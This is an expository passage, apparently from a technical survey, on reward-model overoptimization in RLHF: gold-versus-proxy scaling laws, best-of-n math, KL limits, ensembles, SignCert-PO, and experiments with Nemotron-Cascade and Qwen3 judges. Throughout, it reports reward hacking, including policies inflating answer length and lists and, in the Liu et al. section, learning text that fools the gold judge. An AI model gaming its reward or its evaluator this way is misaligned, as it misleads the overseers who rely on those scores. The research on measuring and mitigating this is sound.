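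The reward model in this case had as many parameters as the policy, so it was not too small. The problem also occurs with scores that aren't learned. Stiennon and colleagues also selected summaries by ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward model, and at a much lower level.

### Gold and proxy rewards

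Measuring this decline precisely would take a great many human labels, because the differences are small and have to be measured at many stages of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing the labelers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They treated its scores as the truth and called them the gold reward.

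The researchers had a policy write pairs of answers and marked the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The score from one of these smaller models is the proxy reward. The researchers trained the policy only on the proxy reward, as in ordinary RLHF, and used the gold reward to check how its answers had changed. Overoptimization begins when the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward is still rising.

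Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that the untrained policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward so that one unit was one standard deviation. In nearly all runs they set the KL penalty to zero so that it would not limit how far training on the proxy reward moved the policy.

### Best-of-n sampling

Gao and colleagues optimized the proxy reward in two ways, through reinforcement learning with PPO and through best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's parameters. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger selection.

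Best-of-n has a KL divergence too, because the answers that survive the selection have a different distribution from the ones the policy wrote. Researchers calculate it directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives a divergence of 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats.

One of the researchers' examples illustrates the selection. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the policy has 1.2 billion parameters, and the proxy has 12 million.

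| n | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy picked the right answer when it had ten to choose from. When it had a hundred, it picked the tornado answer, which was among the extra ninety and which it scored too highly even though it was wrong. Results for a single prompt vary erratically like this as the number of answers grows, and the pattern becomes smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

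### The two curves

The averaged gold reward followed a simple formula for each method. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence, as the distance the policy has moved:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted the constants α and β to the measurements. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors later reduce it.

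With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives a gold reward of 1.6 at d = 2 and a peak of 2.5 at d = 5. The reward falls back to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, where the selected answers are no better than the policy's first attempts. In general, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and has a height of α²/(4β), so halving β would double both the distance at which the reward peaks and the peak reward. These values are only for illustration, because d = 5 means 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.

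The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, it peaks at d ≈ 10.3, or 106 nats, and reaches zero at d ≈ 28. It always reaches zero at e ≈ 2.72 times the peak distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails very near d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

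The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it also fitted the results of a later experiment up to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which kept rising roughly in proportion to d. A developer who watches only the proxy reward would therefore see nothing unusual as the policy passes its peak.

The number of nats at which gold reward peaks for one method does not apply to the other. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement and for the same amount of overoptimization. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward. On that plot, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak gold reward.

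### Why quality falls instead of leveling off

Random error in the proxy would explain disappointing gains, but not a decline. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, selecting for a high proxy reward partly selects for noise that raises the score. Suppose the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed, and the gold reward has three times the variance of the noise. An answer that scores 4 above average on the proxy is then, on average, 3 above average on the gold reward. Selecting for still higher proxy rewards would keep raising the gold reward, by three quarters as much on average.

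Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Longer answers may be better within that data, so the proxy scores them higher, and training then produces answers far longer than any it contains. The 2020 summarization work had found this kind of bias. When a labeler had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters gave it the higher score only 63% of the time. Such an error does little harm while summaries have ordinary lengths, but much more once a policy has learned to exploit it.

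### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a fixed amount of data, both constants in the best-of-n formula changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could keep α the same for every proxy, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Training against a small reward model therefore helped the policy about as much at first as training against a large one, but became harmful earlier. The researchers could also use these trends to predict the peak for a given proxy size.

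More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the labels hardly better than chance. Repeating comparisons helped less than adding new ones. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons left the test loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 of random guessing, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same test loss resist optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

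The result most relevant to training a larger model with a smaller one is that the larger policy did not overoptimize more than the smaller policy. The researchers trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter policy against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, so the larger policy was 500 times the size of the proxy. The larger policy gained less, which is unsurprising because it started from a higher gold reward. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

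This surprised Gao and colleagues, who thought a larger policy might find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. They suggest that reinforcement learning mostly reweights answers the policy could already write, and that a larger policy only starts with a better model of what good answers look like. They also warn that they tried just two policy sizes and may have missed a trend. In experiments from the same year, Pan and colleagues found that more capable systems did more reward hacking, which is a reason to take the warning seriously.

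Neither policy was more capable than its judge in the sense that matters for alignment. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, as many as the larger policy, and both came from the GPT-3 family. The researchers did not expect their policies to be powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they say their laws may not hold for systems that can.

### How much training a set of comparisons supports

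Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The number of comparisons available to guide training and the distance the policy is allowed to move both limit how much the policy can improve. When either is too small, increasing the other doesn't help.

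The derivation imagines a large stock of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of the stock relevant, and the policy has to pick a relevant answer using only the comparisons. Under these assumptions, no policy can beat the following ceiling:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K comes from a general fact about normal distributions. A policy chosen without information about the rewards earns the average reward. If another policy differs from it by K nats, its gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. The smallest of these bounds is σ√(2K). Best-of-n selection gives some intuition for this, because the expected best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n), and picking the best of n answers changes the policy by about log n nats.

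The part with M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of these are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so picking one does no better than average. At best, the policy picks the highest of 2pM normal draws, which grows only as the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

If every answer is relevant to every prompt (p = 1) and K is large enough not to matter, 10,000 comparisons give a ceiling of √(2 log 20,001), or 4.45 standard deviations. With 1,000,000 comparisons the ceiling is 5.39, only about a fifth higher. The increase is larger when comparisons carry over less well from one prompt to another. At p = 0.001, the same hundredfold increase in comparisons raises the ceiling by 58%, from 2.47 to 3.90.

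In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n selection reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M.

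This is strong evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy, and the difference from √log M was not statistically significant. The difference was significant for the two larger proxies, at least with noise-free labels. When the researchers made the labels noisy, with about a third of them wrong, log M fitted slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy. The gold rewards were also not quite normally distributed, so the theory's assumptions held only approximately.

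The law describes the best result achievable with the data, so its curve levels off where those of Gao and colleagues turn downward. In the theory, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, and optimizing too hard against it wastes effort but doesn't make the results worse. Real reward models, by contrast, give confident scores to answers unlike any in their training data. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM), but p is a simplified theoretical quantity that developers can't simply look up.

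### Limits on KL divergence

The KL penalty, the standard precaution in RLHF, performed poorly in these tests. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, as stopping training early would have done. For a given distance, the penalty increased the proxy reward without improving the gold reward. The researchers add that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

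Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with publicly available models. They flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers. With a single reward model, they had to raise the penalty to 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and a penalty that large also prevented a good part of the policy's possible improvement.

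A limit on distance is still worth having, since it stops the policy from going far past the peak of the curve, but it is hard to know where to set it. Developers can't find the peak from the proxy reward, so they have to check samples against a better standard during training, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their labelers.

### Fresh comparisons

Another remedy is to keep collecting comparisons and retraining the reward model as the policy changes, as in the backflip experiment. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If α and β stay the same and the policy covers its total distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, the final gold reward is higher than with a single stage by β × d × log k. In the earlier example, with α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10.3, the reward would be 3.1 with one stage, 5.2 with two and 7.4 with four.

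Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, most of their proxies 70 million, and the gold model 7 billion. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. When they retrained the reward model and restarted the policy from its original state each round, the gold reward stayed positive even at large distances. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best, and using only the latest comparisons gave clearly weaker results. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

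The starting point of each round mattered a great deal. Gao and colleagues' estimate assumes that the policy continues from where the last stage left it. When Wolf and colleagues did this, the policy overoptimized in the early rounds and never recovered. Its average gold reward did not get above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model had improved. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the estimate also assumes short stages, and Wolf and colleagues' rounds were long enough for damage to occur within each one. But a better reward model evidently cannot be relied on to repair a policy that has already overoptimized. Restarting the policy each round avoids the problem but loses the previous round's progress.

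### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can train several reward models instead of improving one, and distrust answers that the models score differently. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

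Suppose five proxies score a decent answer at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and a bad one at 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 4.0, where the 4.0 is a gross error. The bad answer ranks higher by average score, 1.2 to 1.0. The decent answer ranks higher by lowest score, 0.9 to 0.4. It also ranks higher, 1.00 to 0.22, if 0.5 times the variance of each answer's scores is subtracted from their average.

Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization with best-of-n under either of the two cautious rules, even when selecting from 12,500 answers. The plain average still overoptimized when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single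 reward model had needed, prevented it with no noticeable loss in performance.

Results with human preference data were less favorable. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built two kinds of ensemble. In one, the reward models shared a pretrained language model and differed only in their preference training, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. In the other, the models were also pretrained separately. All the reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed on answers selected for high scores, particularly when they had been pretrained separately. When two such models scored the same 16 answers, they ranked different ones first more than half the time.

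Ensembles with separate pretraining therefore worked better. In best-of-n selection, the summaries they chose beat the original policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85% for a single reward model. They also require more compute, because each member must be pretrained separately.

Even these ensembles failed where every member made the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the proportion of its answers in list format rose to roughly 50%. In the human data, about 8% of answers were in list format, and preferred answers were no more likely to be than rejected ones. Summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became short and left out numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. Every member scored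 answers with these changes higher, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the general point. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out, and the trained policy converges on the policy the average reward model would produce. If that average is biased, adding members only brings the policy closer to the biased result. Repeated rounds don't supply useful diversity either. Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from successive rounds and did no better than with the latest one alone, although ensembles improved noticeably when the proxies had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million.

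### A 2026 method for doubtful scores

Newer methods try to get the benefit of an ensemble from a single reward model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from a common form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. An error in the reward model does the most obvious harm when it puts a bad answer above the average, because training then makes that answer more likely.

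Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily this could happen. It divides an answer's distance from the average score by the distance between the reward model's internal representation of that answer and the group's average representation. The result, called the margin here, is the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move the answer across the average. Training then multiplies the answer's influence by 1 − ε/margin, where ε sets the degree of caution. With ε = 0.05, an answer with a margin of 0.30 keeps 83% of its influence. If the margin is 0.025, the factor is −1, so training pushes in the opposite direction.

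The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a gold model ranked the policy's answer above a reference answer. The first three columns are for summaries and the last is for general instructions. Pythia and Qwen2.5 are families of open language models.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
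| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0 | 66.9 | 89.9 | 26.9 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 81.8 | 38.3 |
| BSPO (2025) | 40.4 | 78.3 | 63.1 | 31.3 |
| AdvPO (2024) | 47.0 | 58.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 |

SignCert-PO did best in three of these four settings and added almost nothing to the training time. Its advantage was largest with small reward models and little preference data, and nearly vanished for the 3-billion-parameter model's summaries. BSPO, which changes how developers train the reward model, had the best result in the second column by a wide margin but did badly in the third. The ensembles were somewhat disadvantaged because Ono and colleagues built them from smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable. On the instruction task, ordinary reinforcement learning made the policy much worse than it was before training.

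SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty. With a very weak penalty of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. The researchers also used the gold model's scores to choose the settings for every method. Developers outside an experiment have no gold model and would have to get this information from people.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimization also occurs in direct preference optimization, which uses no separate reward model, and can begin before training has gone through the data once.

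### Where a gold model differs from people

Most of these measurements use a gold model in place of human labelers. The gold model's preferences are correct by definition, so the experiments capture only the errors a proxy makes in imitating its labeler. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. In real RLHF, the labels can also differ from what people want, and the policy can exploit that difference too.

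The riddle shows how much can be missed when the gold model stands in for human judges. The gold model scored "A sponge" at 0.48 and the pothole answer at 0.55, so by the experiment's standard the selection had recovered by n = 30,000. A person would say that the selection found the right answer at n = 10 and then lost it.

The gold model may also make some of the same errors as the proxies, since they are language models of similar design and the proxies learn from its labels. A policy that exploits a shared error raises both rewards, so the measurements don't reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues found a version of this when they evaluated their policies with a large reward model trained on the same human preferences as the smaller ones, and with a separate language model not trained on those preferences. The separate model detected more reward hacking.

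The 2020 experiment is important because its judges were people, and their judgments showed the same rise and fall, although it had few data points. It does not show that the fitted formulas hold for human judgment. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues still listed tests with human preferences and with actual training of the policy as future work.

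## Nemotron-Cascade and the Qwen3 judge experiments: what a larger reward model changes

OpenAI chose a small reward model for InstructGPT, but NVIDIA used one with 72 billion parameters to train Nemotron-Cascade, a December 2025 family of language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the tests behind NVIDIA's decision in *Nemotron-Cascade*.

### One policy and four reward models

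The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models in four sizes (7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters) on 82,000 comparisons. About 46,000 came from public collections of human judgments. The researchers created the rest to include bad answers that were hard to recognize. They paired a weaker model's answer to the real question with a stronger model's answer to a slightly different one, so a reward model that scores answers on polish alone would prefer the wrong answer.

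They then used reward models of different sizes to train the same policy, a 7-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA had already trained on mathematics and code. The main test was ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from real users. A language model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer and estimates which people would prefer. A policy can raise its score by writing longer answers, so ArenaHard also has a style-controlled version, which is meant to separate substance from style.

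The policy trained with the 72B reward model did best on ArenaHard with style control. The 7B reward model gave higher scores to longer answers, and its policy learned to write them. That policy scored much higher without style control than with it, so part of its apparent improvement came from length. Training with the 72B reward model kept answer length far more stable.

The larger reward model also did less harm to other skills. The policy trained with it was about 3% more accurate on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, than the policy trained with the 7B reward model. The competition has only 30 problems, so this amounts to one extra problem at most. On code, the size of the reward model changed results by less than 1%.

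These differences were hard to predict from the reward models' scores on RewardBench, a fixed set of answer pairs for which the better answer is known. The four models scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2. Wang and colleagues found RewardBench useful for rejecting poor reward models, since low-scoring models usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring model did not always produce the best one. The starting model also mattered. A reward model built from the newer Qwen3 14B did slightly worse than one built from the older Qwen2.5 14B, and it scored only 46.4 with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched on.

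### Precautions that a large reward model made unnecessary

Training with the 7B reward model tended to collapse early. To prolong it, the researchers used a KL penalty and squeezed the rewards into a range from −1 to 1, so that a single extreme score could not dominate. They also gave every answer equal weight in the update. Previously, every token had equal weight, so long answers counted for more. The table shows the best policy from each run before it collapsed.

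| Precautions with the 7B reward model | Training step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| KL penalty, equal weight per answer | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| KL penalty, equal weight, limited rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

The last precaution allowed 400 more steps of training and raised the ordinary score by two points, but the style-controlled score fell slightly, so the extra training had apparently improved style more than substance.

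With the 72B reward model and an 8B policy, the researchers could drop all three precautions, including the KL penalty. The policy scored 91.0 on ArenaHard without them and 90.0 with them. The researchers still had to limit the prompts to those in the reward model's training data, because prompts unlike these often made training unstable. They also left out mathematics and competitive programming prompts. In an early run that included mathematics, accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped by 2%.

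### A large gain on ArenaHard and a large loss on IFEval

For the final models, RLHF came right after supervised fine-tuning, and the 72B reward model was nine times the size of the smaller policy and five times the size of the larger one. The next stage trained the policies to follow precise instructions, and a program checked whether they did. The table shows the scores after each stage. The 8B model in the table is the version that can either answer at once or reason first.

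| Model and benchmark | Before RLHF | After RLHF | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ArenaHard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 |
| 8B, IFEval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 |
| 8B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
| 14B, ArenaHard | 76.9 | 93.1 | 90.2 |
| 14B, IFEval | 69.8 | 56.2 | 81.3 |
| 14B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 63.1 | 72.3 | 72.7 |

IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. An answer passes only if it obeys every instruction in the prompt. RLHF raised the 8B model's failure rate on these prompts from under a third to about half.

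Wang and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to prompts in the RLHF data that resembled those in IFEval. The reward model scored answers to these prompts for qualities people tend to like, which can conflict with a strict limit. If a user asks for a summary of at most 300 words, an excellent 320-word summary fails IFEval but may well get a higher reward than a mediocre 290-word one.

A checking program makes the opposite mistake and gives full marks to a terrible 290-word summary. When the researchers used the program alone, ArenaHard scores fell. For the models that always reason first, they combined the program's check with the reward model's score. An answer that broke any instruction got a reward of 0, and an answer that obeyed them all got 1 plus the reward model's score rescaled to between 0 and 1. For the 8B model in the table, they used only the program but turned off the reasoning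 mode during this training, which left the gains from RLHF largely intact.

The reward model's size did not prevent the drop in IFEval scores. The model had been trained on comparisons of general response quality, and the policy's general quality improved. The researchers suspect that a large generative reward model could also check whether responses follow strict instructions, but they left this for later work.

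GPT-4 Turbo, another language model, judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the gain there is not direct evidence that people liked the answers better. The improvement on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, is easier to trust because tests check whether each program works. It is also surprising, since the RLHF data contained no programming problems. The researchers attribute this improvement to RLHF making the models' reasoning less wordy and repetitive, which let them finish more problems within the length limit.

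### Judges that write a verdict

The reward models in Nemotron-Cascade give each answer a number, whereas a generative reward model writes its judgment in words, and developers can let it reason before it decides. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) studied generative judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which were used to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion. All the models came from the Qwen3 family. The policies wrote short stories in response to prompts, a task with no answer key.

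The experiment follows the gold-and-proxy design of Gao and colleagues. The researchers trained a 32B model to serve as the gold judge, using 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit in which the story with more votes counts as the better one. On new pairs, the gold judge agreed with the votes 79% of the time. It then labeled about 22,000 further pairs, which the researchers used to train the smaller judges.

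The Qwen3 judge experiments used two kinds of smaller judge. An answer-only judge reads two stories and immediately writes A or B. It learned by imitating the gold judge's verdicts. A thinking judge writes out its reasoning first, and was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded verdicts matching the gold judge's. This training raised the 4B thinking judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%.

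The researchers then used the judges to train policies with an online version of direct preference optimization (DPO). The policy keeps writing new pairs of stories, the judge picks the better one in each pair, and the policy learns from those choices rather than from a fixed set of comparisons. Because the order of the stories can affect a judge's choice, each judge read every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if the two choices differed.

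Every ten steps, the researchers had the gold judge compare the policy's stories with those of other policies and converted the results into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means the gold judge picks the higher-rated policy's story about 64% of the time.

### Judges larger than the policy

The policies kept improving when the judge was larger than the policy it trained. These are the highest gold ratings in six of the runs:

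| Judge | Policy | Highest gold rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4B answer-only | 4B | 1488 |
| 8B answer-only | 4B | 1549 |
| 14B answer-only | 4B | 1719 |
| 8B thinking | 4B | 1507 |
| 14B thinking | 4B | 1451 |
| 4B answer-only | 8B | 1736 |

Replacing the 4B answer-only judge with a 14B one raised the 4B policy's best rating by 231 points, enough for the gold judge to prefer its stories about 79% of the time. For thinking judges, going from 8B to 14B brought no further gain.

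Doubling the size of the policy and keeping the 4B answer-only judge worked about as well as using the 14B judge. A larger judge adds compute only during training, while a larger policy adds compute every time somebody uses it. In a formula fitted to all 16 runs in the main comparison, each doubling of an answer-only judge's size adds about 136 points, and each doubling of its policy's size adds about 176. Because the formula has six fitted numbers and each combination was run only once, it describes these experiments but would be a poor basis for predicting others.

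### Accurate judges that trained worse policies

At every size, thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of the time. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters. Policies trained with thinking judges also lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

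The same thing happened within a single judge's training. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of the 4B thinking judge as it learned, and a copy that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later copy that was 82.3% accurate. This could be chance, because ratings in these experiments fluctuate considerably. In one comparison, a policy's rating rose 128 points in ten steps.

Accuracy on a fixed test might not carry over to training, for at least two reasons. The test pairs were human-written stories, while in training the judge compared the policy's own stories, which changed as the policy learned. Two judges with the same error rate can also make their mistakes on different pairs, and some pairs change the policy more than others.

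For reward models that give a number, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives another reason. Accuracy measures only whether the better answer gets the higher score. A reward model that scores a good answer 0.71 and a bad one 0.69 ranks them correctly, but the policy can learn little from such a small difference. With the β and reference model from the earlier worked example, the best policy would write the good answer only 51% of the time, instead of 88%. In the paper's experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied little trained the policy less well than some reward models that made mistakes. This cannot explain the Qwen3 judge results in the same way, because a verdict of A or B does not show how much better one answer is.

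The result for reasoning judges may depend on how they were trained to reason. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on general requests that at first seems to show the opposite. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Every policy trained with a judge that answered directly ended in reward hacking. Larger judges delayed it, but even one with 14 billion parameters didn't prevent it. When the policies were trained with 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold judge's ratings of them kept rising.

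These reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning before any reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that step, their reasoning judges also led to reward hacking. Raychev and colleagues trained their thinking judges with reinforcement learning alone. Their gold judge doesn't write out any reasoning, so the thinking judges had none to imitate.

Liu and colleagues read the highly rated answers and found that the policy had stopped helping users and had learned to write text that fooled the gold judge. The same text also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge on a newer version of ArenaHard. A judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning may well copy its weaknesses too. The finding is a reason for caution about large ArenaHard gains in general, but Nemotron-Cascade also improved on programming tests, which makes it unlikely that its ArenaHard gains came from fooling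 the judge.

### Limits of the creative-writing results

Raychev and colleagues' gold judge was itself an answer-only model, so the answer-only judges may have done well partly because they shared its tendencies. To check this, the researchers used a much larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, to compare the best stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the story from answer-only training in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. That included 17 of 40 comparisons for policies trained with 4B judges and 25 of 40 for those trained with 14B judges. These results neither confirm nor refute the answer-only judges' advantage, and no people rated the stories.

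The highest-rated stories were also very similar. When a 4B answer-only judge trained a 4B policy, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. A judge that reads two stories at a time can't detect that the same opening appears in hundreds of others, though a person who asked for several stories would quickly notice the repetition.

The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained. Answer-only judges learned by imitation and thinking judges by reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

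### Whether larger policies overoptimize sooner

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not overoptimize more than a smaller one against the same reward model. The runs with a 4B thinking judge seem to contradict this. The 8B policy reached the highest gold rating of the four policies, but it peaked near step 130 and then declined. The 4B policy peaked near step 320, and the two smaller policies were still near their best at the end, around step 460.

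With answer-only judges, however, the 8B policy peaked later than the 4B policy, at step 450 rather than step 420, with both peaks close to the end of training. This suggests that larger policies are not always quicker to find a judge's weaknesses, although training may have ended before the 8B policy began to decline.

Another difference is that Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence from the reference model, while Raychev and colleagues compared them at the same training step. A larger policy may move farther from the reference model in each step, in which case it could peak at an earlier step but at the same KL divergence. The surviving KL measurements from the Qwen3 experiments are not reliable enough to check this. Gao and colleagues could also compare the proxy and gold rewards directly, whereas each Qwen3 judge has its own rating scale.

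The training methods also differed. Gao and colleagues used reward models that output numbers, usually without a KL penalty, while DPO restrains the policy through β. In a separate test with an answer-only judge, Raychev and colleagues got the best gold rating with the weakest restraint they tried. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from under 400 to more than 1,100, so restraint reduced quality more than it protected it in runs of this length.

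The older result therefore still holds in its own setting, but it may not hold for every kind of judge. A developer who moves to a larger policy and keeps the same thinking judge has reason to check the policy's answers earlier in training.

### When a small reward model is enough

Small reward models have done well at narrow tasks. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes reward models that specialize in code. Policies trained with the 1.7B version averaged 35.4 on a set of programming benchmarks, compared with 33.2 for an older 7B code reward model and 29.3 for a general 8B one. The general model had scored higher than the 1.7B specialist on a fixed test of reward models, so the test ranking again did not match the training results. Size still helped within the CodeScaler family, where policies trained with the 8B version averaged 38.6.

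Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, trained separate specialist reward models of only 400 million parameters for reasoning, safety and conversation. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the specialist scored 91.2, slightly above a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The safety specialist came close to the larger model (89.3 to 92.8), but the conversation specialist fell well short (78.8 to 89.7). A single 400-million-parameter model trained for all three areas scored 75.6 overall, compared with 86.4 for the specialists. The small models had an advantage because they saw both answers at once, while the benchmark's official method scores each answer separately. Pan did not use any of them to train a policy, which is a serious gap because test scores and training results have often diverged.

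More data can also partly make up for a smaller model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on 26 million curated comparisons. Their average score in one set of tests rose from 68.8 at 0.6B parameters to 72.1 at 1.7B, 74.9 at 4B and 76.2 at 8B, with a smaller gain at each step.

The most striking success of small reward models depended on giving them a reference answer. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), Dou, Liu and colleagues trained reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters to recognize whether two answers came from the same language model, then fine-tuned them on human rankings. During reinforcement learning, the reward model compares the policy's answer with the reference, a good answer that a person or a strong language model wrote in advance.

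With this help, the 1.8B reward model raised the average score of a 32B policy, about 18 times its size, from 64.5 to 68.6 on 20 benchmarks, and the 7B reward model raised it to 70.5. A conventional 72B reward model, used without reference answers, raised it to 67.2.

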